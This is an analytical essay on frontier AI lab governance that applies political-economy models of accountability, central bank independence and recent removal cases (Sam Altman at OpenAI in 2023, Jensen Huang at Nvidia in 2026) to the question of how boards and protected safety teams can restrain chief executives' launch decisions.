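In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, Timothy Besley and Anne Case (1995) compared US governors who could run again with those barred by limits on consecutive terms, using data from 1950 to 1986. When a Democratic governor couldn't run again, taxes and spending changed, and state income was lower. They found no such change under Republicans.

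These governors knew they would not face the voters again, but that didn't make them manage their states' economies better. A term limit differs from a long fixed term, though, because it removes the next election but also brings the end of the job closer, and either could affect a governor's decisions.

*How Elections Matter* (2006), by John List and Daniel Sturm, looked at state spending on the environment. Once governors couldn't run again, they tended to spend less in states where environmental groups had many members and more in states where such groups were small. They had apparently been adjusting their policies to suit voters, and stopped when they no longer needed their votes. This fits the worked example, in which leaders on a fixed term follow their own preferences.

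### When accountability leads to pandering

Leaders *pander* when they choose what their overseers favor despite believing it is wrong. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole asked when the risk of pandering justifies protecting an official from the voters.

Their model has two periods. In each, an official knows which of two actions is right, but the public knows only which one is more likely to be. Some officials share the public's goals, while others want the opposite. Taking the action they prefer is worth G to an official, and holding office is worth another R. If δ is the weight they put on the future, officials whose preferred action is unpopular will pander when

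δ(G + R) > G

With G = 10, R = 8 and δ = 0.9, the left-hand side is 16.2, so the official panders. If the office brings no other benefits, R is 0 and the left-hand side falls to 9, so the official does the unpopular thing and loses the job.

In the model, G is the same in both periods. If the later decision mattered twice as much, even an official who cared nothing for the perks of office would pander, because 0.9 × 20 is 18, which is more than the 10 at stake in the first period. A chief executive who believes that the most dangerous models are still to come might similarly launch a model too early in order to still be in charge when the more dangerous ones arrive.

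Suppose that a lab's board favors launching, that launching is right 60 percent of the time, and that 75 percent of possible chief executives share the board's goals. The table shows how often the chief executive makes the right decision.

| Chief executive | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Protected from dismissal | 75% | 75% |
| Removable, but follows their own judgment | 75% | 79% |
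| Removable, and panders | 60% | 75% |

The 79 percent is the proportion of chief executives who share the board's goals after the board replaces those who delayed. Suppose 100 chief executives follow their own judgment, and 75 of them share the board's goals. Of those 75, 45 launch, as do 10 of the other 25. The board keeps these 55 and replaces the 45 who delayed, of whom 30 share its goals and 15 don't. About 34 of the replacements share its goals, which brings the total to 79. If all the chief executives pander, the board can't tell which of them share its goals.

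Protecting the chief executive from removal works better here than having one who panders to the board, but only because the chief executive is right more often than the board. If directors understood the risks well enough to be right 80 percent of the time, a chief executive who did whatever the board wanted would make a better first decision than a protected one. The same would be true if only 40 percent of possible chief executives shared the board's goals.

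Maskin and Tirole conclude that protecting officials from removal is most useful when the public knows little about the right decision, would find it hard to learn more, and must wait a long time for the results. This describes a lab's stockholders better than its directors, who can read the test results. But Maskin and Tirole also think that protected officials should have less discretion than accountable ones and should not make the most important decisions. Launching a potentially dangerous model is a highly technical decision, which by their reasoning favors protecting the lab head who makes it, but it is also extremely important, which favors leaving it to someone accountable.

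They also discuss policies that benefit a majority at a minority's expense. An official who needs the majority's votes may ignore the harm to everyone else. At a lab, the people without a vote are nearly the whole population rather than a minority. Making the chief executive accountable to the board helps them only if the directors care what happens to them.

*Leadership and Pandering* (2001), by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, argues that a leader who is almost certain to win or lose the next vote has little reason to pander. The temptation is greatest when the outcome of the vote is in doubt and voters probably won't learn in time whether the leader's decision was right. A board could therefore reduce pandering by waiting for the results of extra testing before judging the chief executive who ordered it.

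Leaders can also err in the opposite direction, by choosing an unpopular policy they believe is wrong in order to look better informed than the voters. Canes-Wrone and her coauthors call this "fake leadership." A chief executive might announce a safety delay they privately considered pointless, and the board might never find out.

### Central bankers

Central bankers are probably the closest public counterpart to a chief executive who delays a model for safety. Raising interest rates puts people out of work within months, while inflation takes years to fall. Under Paul Volcker, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in 1979, US interest rates rose to nearly 20 percent, and unemployment reached 10.8 percent in late 1982. Inflation fell from more than 14 percent in 1980 to less than 4 percent in 1983. An official whom the president could dismiss at will might not have stayed in office long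 enough for inflation to fall.

The Federal Reserve's governors serve terms of up to fourteen years, and the president can remove them only for cause. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, adds that the terms are staggered, so no president can quickly replace the whole leadership, and that the bank funds itself with interest from government securities rather than money from Congress. He argues that without such protection, presidents might stimulate the economy before every election, even if that damaged it later.

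Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993) that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Adam Posen objected that strong opposition to inflation, especially from a country's banks, may lead the country to choose both central bank independence and low inflation. If he is right, protecting the central bank achieves little where nobody powerful wants low inflation. The same problem arises with companies that choose their own protection.

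A chief executive's job differs from a central banker's in ways that make protection from removal riskier. Governments publish inflation figures every month, so people could judge Volcker's policy within a few years, while a successful safety delay may never produce a visible result. Central bankers also have a narrow task set by law, no shares in a business they regulate, and no competitor trying to take their customers. A lab's head of safety testing can have a narrow task and no sales targets, and so resembles a protected central banker more closely than the chief executive does.

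### Independent safety teams inside a lab

Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, proposes protecting a lab's safety teams rather than its chief executive. His main example is OpenAI in October 2024. Its Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and the published rules did not protect members from dismissal. If the team found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore depended for its information on people the chief executive had chosen.

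Caputo suggests that labs require the board to approve appointments to these teams and protect their members from removal. The lab would also set aside money for the teams that didn't depend on its growth, so that nobody would risk their livelihood by contradicting the chief executive. He acknowledges that this would cause friction and use resources, and he thinks labs would still need outside regulation.

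This goes further than letting only the board dismiss the head of testing. It would also let a lab combine the two tenure rules by making testers hard to dismiss and the chief executive easy to dismiss. In the earlier example with 200 labs, boards that received testers' reports roughly halved the number of careless leaders in a year. Protecting testers would make such reports more likely, and the board could still act on them.

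Under this proposal, however, directors who mainly want revenue could approve compliant testers and then protect them for years. Protected testers may also become too cautious, since they would share the blame for a disaster but lose little from a delay.

### What happened to the independent agencies

The agencies Caputo used as models have since lost much of their protection from removal. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Trump claimed none of these grounds and told the commissioners their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

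On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the FTC's members from removal without cause.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* directly covers only the Federal Trade Commission. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. In October the Court declined to hear a case brought by Gwynne Wilcox, a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge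 to NLRB Member Removal* (2026) describes this as confirmation that the ruling extends to that board.

Slaughter had said in an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) that independence lets commissioners decide on the merits and the facts. Roberts doubted that protected officials are free of pressure, and argued that they often become more dependent on Congress instead. Similarly, a lab's chief executive who no longer fears the board may pay more attention to investors or a large customer.

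The ruling rests on the president's constitutional powers, so it doesn't stop a private company from protecting its chief executive or its testers from removal. But it shows how fragile such protection can be. The FTC's protection began in 1914 and lasted more than a century before the Court changed its position, while a lab's might last only until whoever can amend its bylaws or contracts wants to end it.

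On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, in August 2025 over claims that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before she took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that five of the nine justices upheld the governors' protection and ruled that the president must give them notice and a hearing before removing them. They also allowed Cook to stay in office while her case continued. A dismissed German manager, by contrast, stays out of office unless a final court ruling overturns the dismissal.

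The majority didn't define "cause" precisely. It rejected both the government's view that any concern about a governor's conduct or competence was enough and Cook's narrower definition. A lab that wanted to protect its chief executive would have to decide how serious misconduct must be to justify removal, and whether conduct from before the appointment counts.

Even strong protection hasn't ended the pressure on Cook. In October, Trump, who has criticized the Federal Reserve for not cutting interest rates as he wants, ordered a White House hearing on the mortgage claims, according to *Lisa Cook faces mortgage allegations as Trump renews bid to oust her* (2026). Her lawyers say she did not commit fraud. The hearing is set for December 14, and Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) reports that she will not attend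 it in its current form. A board that resented a safety delay but could dismiss its chief executive only for cause might likewise search old expense claims for grounds to do so.

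## The 2023 removal of Sam Altman and why it was reversed

OpenAI's board could remove Sam Altman at will, and it did so on a Friday in November 2023. By the following Tuesday, the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were giving up their seats.

### A board with no stockholders above it

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed far more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit company that capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board kept control of both. The investors, including Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, got no board seats (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*).

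A nonprofit also has no stockholders who can vote its directors out. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, adds that usually only the directors themselves and the state's attorney general can sue a nonprofit's board for neglecting its duties. At Westech, John Gorman could have used his majority of the votes to replace the board, but nobody outside OpenAI's board had the votes to replace it.

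Six people sat on the board. Three worked at OpenAI. They were Altman, Greg Brockman, who was president and chair, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. None of the outside directors held shares in OpenAI. The three of them could not outvote the three insiders, so they needed Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman.

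### How the directors lost confidence

Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now has a rival lab, accused Altman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. Several people involved in the dismissal testified, and the trial exhibits included their private messages.

Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, recalled the board's "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, as The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account fits Toner's on this point.

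Toner had made wider accusations in a 2024 podcast, summarised in Shibu's *Former OpenAI Board Member Reveals Why She Had CEO Sam Altman Fired*. She said Altman had withheld information from the board and lied to it for years. She said he had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company, without telling the others that he owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

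Some complaints came from Altman's own executives. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, wrote him a list of criticisms in September 2022, including that constant panic and changing priorities caused chaos. She testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

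By some accounts, Murati passed screenshots and other material to Sutskever, who then sent the outside directors a 52-page memo. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the board significantly advanced its own concerns.

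Altman and Toner had also argued about a paper she co-wrote, which praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot. The Decoder, citing press reports, says Altman then met other directors one at a time to try to get her removed from the board, playing their statements off against each other.

### From Friday to Tuesday

On November 16, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever told Altman on a video call the next day. Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly found out one minute before the public did.

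The directors wrote in their announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). They gave no examples and predicted a seamless transition. They also removed Brockman as chair and expected him to stay at the company, but he promptly resigned. Microsoft at first appeared to accept the change, saying it remained committed to "Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023).

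Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house, according to a New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. He says his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. On one call, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and participants remember him replying that he couldn't change his personality. His texts suggest that the directors spent part of the weekend discussing his return.

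By Sunday evening the directors had decided against bringing Altman back. Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces texts in which Murati, who had been trying to get him reinstated, told him about her meeting with them. She said they wanted a new chief executive in place that night and had chosen Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. She also said they didn't care if everyone quit. Shortly before midnight, Altman suggested a petition in which all the staff would threaten to leave.

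At 1:16 on Monday morning, Murati asked Nadella to confirm that Microsoft would offer every OpenAI employee a job in a new subsidiary at the same pay. He confirmed it at 7:10. That morning she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that nearly 500 people, including Sutskever, had signed the petition. The petition, which listed Murati's name first, demanded that the directors reinstate Altman and Brockman and then resign. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技.

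Shear was not a reliable ally for the board either. He threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article on the crisis. On Tuesday evening, the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board, with the technology executive Bret Taylor as chair and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo as members. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

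### What WilmerHale found

In December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They concluded that the old directors had dismissed him because they no longer trusted him, and that their public statement had given their reasons accurately.

According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers criticized the directors for acting hastily, giving important stakeholders no notice, and not letting Altman respond. They found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and not foreseen how much it would destabilize the company.

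WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." These findings are compatible because a board that can dismiss a chief executive at will can do so even when the executive's conduct doesn't require it. Very little conduct would require dismissal. The summary therefore doesn't establish that the directors were wrong to dismiss Altman.

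OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. The deal that brought Altman back also created the board whose committee hired WilmerHale, and that committee had an interest in closing the matter.

The finding about safety and Toner's complaint about OpenAI's safety processes can both be true. The directors may have doubted what Altman told them about safety without objecting to any particular model. In SRF's January 2026 interview *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, Toner said the board was not getting the information it needed to make sure the company did the right thing.

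Murati described her concerns as entirely about management, while the New York Times reported at the time that Sutskever thought Altman was releasing products too quickly. But nobody has claimed that Altman was fired for refusing a delay such as three more months of testing. His dismissal is therefore better evidence about whether a board can make a removal last than about how a chief executive weighs a safety delay.

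### What the trial left undecided

In court, Musk's lawyer put it to Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to them or misled them. Altman replied that he didn't agree, The Mendocino Voice reports. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) quotes McCauley describing a "toxic culture of lying." Altman denied that too.

All of these witnesses have something at stake. Murati now runs a rival lab, Toner and McCauley were defending their own votes, and Musk was asking the court to remove Altman from his job. Even so, the testimony of two executives who worked with Altman every day carries some weight, especially as both had backed his return.

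On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit purpose (Fortune, 2026), and the case did not require anyone to decide whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. The judge formally adopted the verdict two days later, and Musk's competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft continued alongside court-ordered mediation, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*.

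Witnesses also disagree about the board's approach to Anthropic after the dismissal. Sutskever said in a deposition that Anthropic was at first excited about merging with OpenAI, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. He recalled that Toner had suggested the merger and that other directors were much keener on it than he was. Toner has publicly denied both claims, according to Marketing AI Institute.

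| Question | What the evidence supports | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the board act? | The directors no longer trusted what Altman told them | Whether he deceived them deliberately, and about what |
| Was it about safety? | WilmerHale found no objection to product safety or the pace of development | Whether Altman misinformed the board about safety processes |
| What was Murati's part? | She criticized Altman, accepted the interim post and signed the petition first | How far she encouraged the board to dismiss him |
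| Did the board consider a merger? | It talked to Anthropic during the crisis | Who proposed the idea and who supported it |
| Would the staff have left? | More than 700 threatened to | How many would have gone |

### Why the dismissal did not last

OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. According to *Amoral Drift*, they had been due to sell some of their shares to outside investors, who began pulling out after the dismissal and considered valuing the shares at zero. A share sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1 million at the earlier price were now worth about $2.8 million.

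But employees had other reasons to want Altman back. In November 2026, he told an interviewer that they had supported him because of a shared mission, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). Toner thinks the staff may have been led to believe that the only alternative to Altman's return was the destruction of the company. One trial witness said she had supported his return because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

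Comparing signing rates among employees with large and small shareholdings would do little to separate these motives, because more than nine in ten employees signed. Signing may also have become easier as the list grew, since joining 500 colleagues is less risky than being among the first ten. Money probably explains much of the staff's urgency, but we can't tell how much from the signatures alone.

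Microsoft could have taken the even more drastic step of withholding the computing power OpenAI ran on. Altman had once said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work. But Nadella told Bloomberg during the crisis that he planned to remain in business with OpenAI, and his published texts with Murati contain no threat to cut it off.

Microsoft's job offer probably mattered more, because it let employees threaten to leave together while keeping their pay and continuing the same work. Otherwise they would have had to find new jobs separately, and Murati was already worried about losing researchers to Google DeepMind and Musk. The offer also meant that even if the directors had been willing to let OpenAI fail for the sake of its mission, the same people could have built similar models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would oversee them.

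The directors' silence made it harder for anyone to take their side. Employees knew the board had accused Altman of not being candid, but not what it believed he had concealed. Toner did not give her main examples publicly until May 2024, six months after the employees' petition. If the directors had published some of their evidence on the first day, some employees might have hesitated to sign.

Even a fuller explanation might not have been enough. Sutskever had written the memo against Altman, and Murati had described many of the problems. On Sunday evening the directors explained all their reasons to her again. Sutskever and Murati both still signed the petition. They apparently thought that losing the company would be worse than keeping a chief executive they didn't trust, and other employees might have made the same choice if they had known as much as these two did.

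The lack of a committed successor helps explain the reversal, even though the directors named Murati in the same document that dismissed Altman. Naming her met the basic requirement of Germany's constructive vote of no confidence. But Helmut Kohl, who became chancellor through such a vote, wanted the job and had a majority behind him. According to Toner's testimony, Murati didn't want the interim post unless the board could legitimize its decision, and within two days she was working to reverse it. The directors then replaced her with an outsider the staff had no reason to follow.

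Sutskever's change of sides hurt the other directors' credibility more than their voting position. After the removal of Altman and Brockman, four directors remained, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote Sutskever. But Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, was now asking for him back, which must have made the others' position very hard to defend. They were also under personal pressure. According to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023), Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her.

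The threat of mass resignation probably decided the outcome, and Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. The board's failure to explain its decision and the successor's unwillingness to take the job also mattered, because they left no group inside OpenAI with a reason to oppose Altman's return. This ranking is an inference from the order of events, and we can't test what would have happened without the share sale or with a successor who wanted the job.

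### Staff and suppliers as superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift* offers a more general explanation. Its title is a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use for how companies give up their social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a buyer plans to raise a clean company's profits by polluting, and so offers a high price for it. A stockholder with a tiny stake may dislike pollution but sell anyway, since one person's refusal won't stop the deal. Directors who expect such an offer may have the company start polluting first, to keep control.

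The usual defence is to take power away from stockholders, and OpenAI had done this about as thoroughly as a company can. But startups rarely have enough cash to pay for top researchers and large amounts of computing power, so OpenAI gave its staff and Microsoft a share of its future profits. *Amoral Drift* calls the staff and Microsoft *superstakeholders*, meaning people or companies that have a large stake in the profits and also supply something the company cannot do without.

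An ordinary stockholder who dislikes a decision can complain or sell. Employees who hold shares, or "superstakeholders", can also stop the company's work. Employees who earn only a salary tend to prefer a stable company because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails, while those with shares may welcome the gamble because they could become rich if it succeeds.

This describes the balance of power at OpenAI well. It explains less convincingly why people used that power, and *Amoral Drift* concedes that it is speculating about what happened. In November 2023, the staff chose between a leader they knew and a decision nobody would explain. They did not have to choose between profit and safety, because the directors had not told them that safety was at stake.

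A mission-led board might have more success defending a specific delay than OpenAI's board had defending Altman's dismissal. Three months without a new model would cost employees some money, but it probably wouldn't lead investors to consider writing their stakes down to zero. But if a series of delays let a rival take most of the lab's customers, staff and suppliers would have much the same reason to revolt as in 2023.

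*Amoral Drift* suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents, with an outside body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust judging the results. But such awards usually pay out after about three years, and the worst harms might take longer to appear. Another suggestion is low-cost debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission, which would shrink everyone else's stake. A lab would need lenders willing to accept a low return for the sake of its mission, and there may not be enough of them to fund its data centers.

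### Would OpenAI have fallen apart?

Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (quoted in Bensinger and Babu, 2026). At a conference in June 2026, she said the company would probably have disintegrated if she hadn't acted quickly to bring Altman back.

Murati had seen the danger from inside the company, and the more than 700 signatures on the employee letter support her view. But the view is also convenient for her, because she helped gather those signatures. Toner blames Murati for not supporting the board's decision in front of the staff. She says Murati was waiting to see which side would win and didn't realize how much her own choice would influence the outcome.

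The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Suppose each employee would stay if at least 70 percent of colleagues did, and would otherwise leave for Microsoft. Then everyone stays if they all expect 90 percent to stay, but everyone leaves if they all expect only 20 percent to. By Monday, Murati could have been right that the company was about to collapse, and Toner could still be right that Murati's support on Friday would have changed what employees expected.

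Murati and the directors also seem to have judged the outcome by different standards, since she wanted to keep OpenAI together and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission. In November 2026, an interviewer asked Toner whether she would make the same decision again. According to Infobae, she answered "of course" and said the directors had known it would be painful. She added that the world is in a bad position if its hopes depend on one person being trustworthy.

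### What later leaders and directors could learn

Altman acknowledged in an old podcast interview, which Musk's side used at the trial, that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work." He called this a governance failure, California Insider reports.

Altman survived without the voting control that protects a founder like Mark Zuckerberg. He held no shares in OpenAI directly, which in 2026 he called a mistake because it had confused people about his motives. What protected him was the loyalty of his staff and a partner ready to hire them. Another chief executive might conclude that popularity with researchers would protect them better than a clause in an employment contract.

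The effect of a board's removal power on safety decisions depends on how often leaders expect dismissals to last. In the earlier worked example, the indifferent leader ignored a safety-minded board's threat of dismissal if staff and investors would reverse half of its dismissals. The threat works in that example only if more than 62.5 percent of dismissals last, so the leader would also ignore it if four in ten were reversed.

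The loss of deterrence may also be uneven. Employees who want their shares to rise might fight the dismissal of a chief executive who launches too fast, but accept the dismissal of one who delays too often. The threat of dismissal would then weaken for safety-minded boards but not for commercially minded ones. This is an inference from the superstakeholder argument, and loyalty could outweigh employees' financial interest, so a cautious leader whom the researchers admired might get the same protection as Altman.

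Most chief executives have no reason to expect to be reinstated after a dismissal, as Altman was. His return came from an unusual combination of a pending share sale, employees who were hard to replace, and a partner, Microsoft, that could hire all of them within days. A dismissal might last at a lab with a strong second-in-command or a staff already unhappy with its leader. Still, the threat of dismissal restrains leaders less if they believe they would survive it, and OpenAI's example gives them some grounds to believe that.

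Directors have learned that they can lose their own seats if a dismissal fails. Of the four who voted to remove Altman, only D'Angelo kept his. Boards already dismissed few chief executives, and this outcome probably made directors at the labs even more reluctant to do so. It may also have damaged the standing of boards generally. Mint's *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up* makes the same complaint about Nvidia's reversal in November 2026.

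A board could prepare better by collecting signed statements from the executives who complained, drafting a public explanation, and finding a successor who would defend the decision to the staff. It might also ask the lab's largest supplier in advance to keep providing computing power. These preparations take time and involve more people, any of whom might warn the chief executive. OpenAI's directors kept their plan secret until the last minute, so Altman couldn't stop the vote, but when the staff revolted, they had no commitments from Murati or Microsoft.

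## The instability that a removal can cause

A board that dismisses a careless chief executive can still make the lab less safe for a while. The lab may lose its direction, some of its staff, its funding or customers, and its attention to safety. Some of these losses slow the lab down, which can give people more time to test models, while others make it less careful without slowing it down.

### When a slower lab is a safer one

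A dismissal may leave nobody with enough authority to settle large questions, such as whether to begin a new training run. An interim chief executive might put them off, which lowers the risk if the lab was about to train a model it didn't understand. But hesitation favors plans already under way. If a launch is already scheduled when testers ask for three months to test the model, an interim chief may find it easier to let the launch go ahead than to cancel it.

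Losing staff also slows a lab, but those who leave may speed up whoever hires them. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and a messy dismissal delays it by six months. The most advanced models then arrive only three months later, and the rival builds them first. This lowers the risk if the rival is at least as careful, but a reckless rival could make things worse overall. If the rival also hires the researchers who left, even that three-month delay might disappear.

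A lab that loses investors or customers can buy fewer chips, but it also needs revenue more urgently. A successor who has just lost a large customer would find it harder to justify going three months without releasing a new model. Lost funding probably lowers risk if the lab responds by shrinking its training runs, but raises it if the lab cuts testing instead.

Removing a lab's head can weaken its safety work during the transition. Models already on sale still need monitoring while executives are busy calming staff and investors, and testers may not know who will read their warnings. Safety teams also tend to be small, so losing five of 20 testers does much more damage than losing five of 1,000 engineers.

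### Evidence from sudden absences

Companies often change leaders when something is already going wrong, so a fall in profits after a dismissal may have little to do with the dismissal. In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon avoided much of this problem by studying chief executives who were hospitalized. Illness has less to do with the state of the business than a dismissal does, and the same person usually returns afterward. They linked Danish health records to the accounts of roughly 13,000 small and medium-sized companies and examined how a company's results changed when its chief executive was ill.

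At the Danish companies studied, profitability and investment both fell while chief executives were in hospital. Illness among other senior managers had no similar effect. The losses were larger in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled staff, and a frontier lab fits both descriptions. But the Danish companies were far smaller than a lab, and a chief executive with 30 employees may personally handle the main customers. A dismissal also differs from a hospital stay because it brings in someone new rather than leaving the post empty for a short time.

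In their 2005 paper *Do Leaders Matter?*, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. They found that economic growth often changed afterward, for better or worse, and that the effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face few constraints. If companies behave the same way, a lab that shares power among its executives and board should be steadier after a removal than one that depends on a single founder.

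Gary Ballinger and Jeremy Marcel found in 2010 that companies that used an interim chief executive performed worse and were more likely to fail later, unless the board's chair filled the post. Selection may explain part of this, because boards tend to name an interim chief when a crisis has caught them unprepared.

*Passing Probation*, a 2015 paper by Guoli Chen and colleagues, found that interim chief executives tended to use accounting choices to make earnings look better, and that those who did so were more likely to get the permanent job. Strong oversight reduced this behavior. An interim chief at a lab who wanted to stay might likewise prefer a successful launch to three months of testing, even if the board had dismissed the previous leader for being careless.

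### Jensen Huang's eleven days away from Nvidia

In November 2026, Nvidia lost its chief executive and co-founder, Jensen Huang, and took him back eleven days later. The case is an imperfect parallel to a board removal at a frontier lab, because Nvidia makes the chips that labs use to train and run their models, and the issue was Huang's personal conduct and its link to national security, not AI safety. Huang also formally resigned, although an Associated Press report in Business Standard, *Nvidia board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO*, describes him as "apparently ousted by the board."

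Huang had admitted to staff on November 8 that he had been unfaithful to his wife. One affair was with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia. US authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia's chips to China, and suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Another was with a senior Nvidia executive who reported to him.

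The board accepted Huang's resignation on November 11, according to a securities filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors*. Nvidia announced the resignation the next day. Finance chief Colette Kress became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair. Nvidia said it would look for a permanent successor inside and outside the company and expected its operations and product plans to continue without interruption.

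Within 24 hours, two investors published an open letter asking the board to consider Huang's return, according to CNA's *Inside the ‘war room’ that lobbied Donald Trump*. By November 18, more than 198,000 people had signed a petition to reinstate him, including 10,024 who described themselves as current employees. Those figures, published in Mint's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan*, come from the campaign's own website.

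On November 17, Huang offered to come back if the board wanted him. Hours later, Jones told investors that Huang had resigned after disclosing behavior inconsistent with the code of conduct. Jones said the board did "not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" (Engadget, *NVIDIA's board chair says the company is not considering reinstating Jensen Huang*) and refused to take questions about it. None of the eight analysts on the call asked about Huang by name, although one asked how the company would keep its staff (Hanson, 2026, *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*).

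### What the share price measured

Nvidia reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on the day Jones ruled out Huang's return, but its shares kept falling. By November 19, they had lost 16 percent since the resignation, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Headed for Its 7th Straight Daily Decline* (2026). They fell another 14 percent the next day, which finanzen.at's *Here's Why Nvidia Stock Crashed on Friday* (2026) attributes to reports that the US securities regulator was investigating Nvidia's accounting. Huang's absence therefore can't explain the whole decline.

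Much of Nvidia's loss in value also came before Huang left. *Nvidia chair dismisses idea of rehiring Huang and vows fast search* (2026) puts the company's value on November 17 at $3.8 trillion, about $2 trillion below its early October peak. The shares had fallen about 11 percent since his resignation, so the company must have been worth roughly $4.3 trillion when he resigned. About three quarters of the $2 trillion loss had already happened by then, during weeks when investors were also worried about the AI industry in general.

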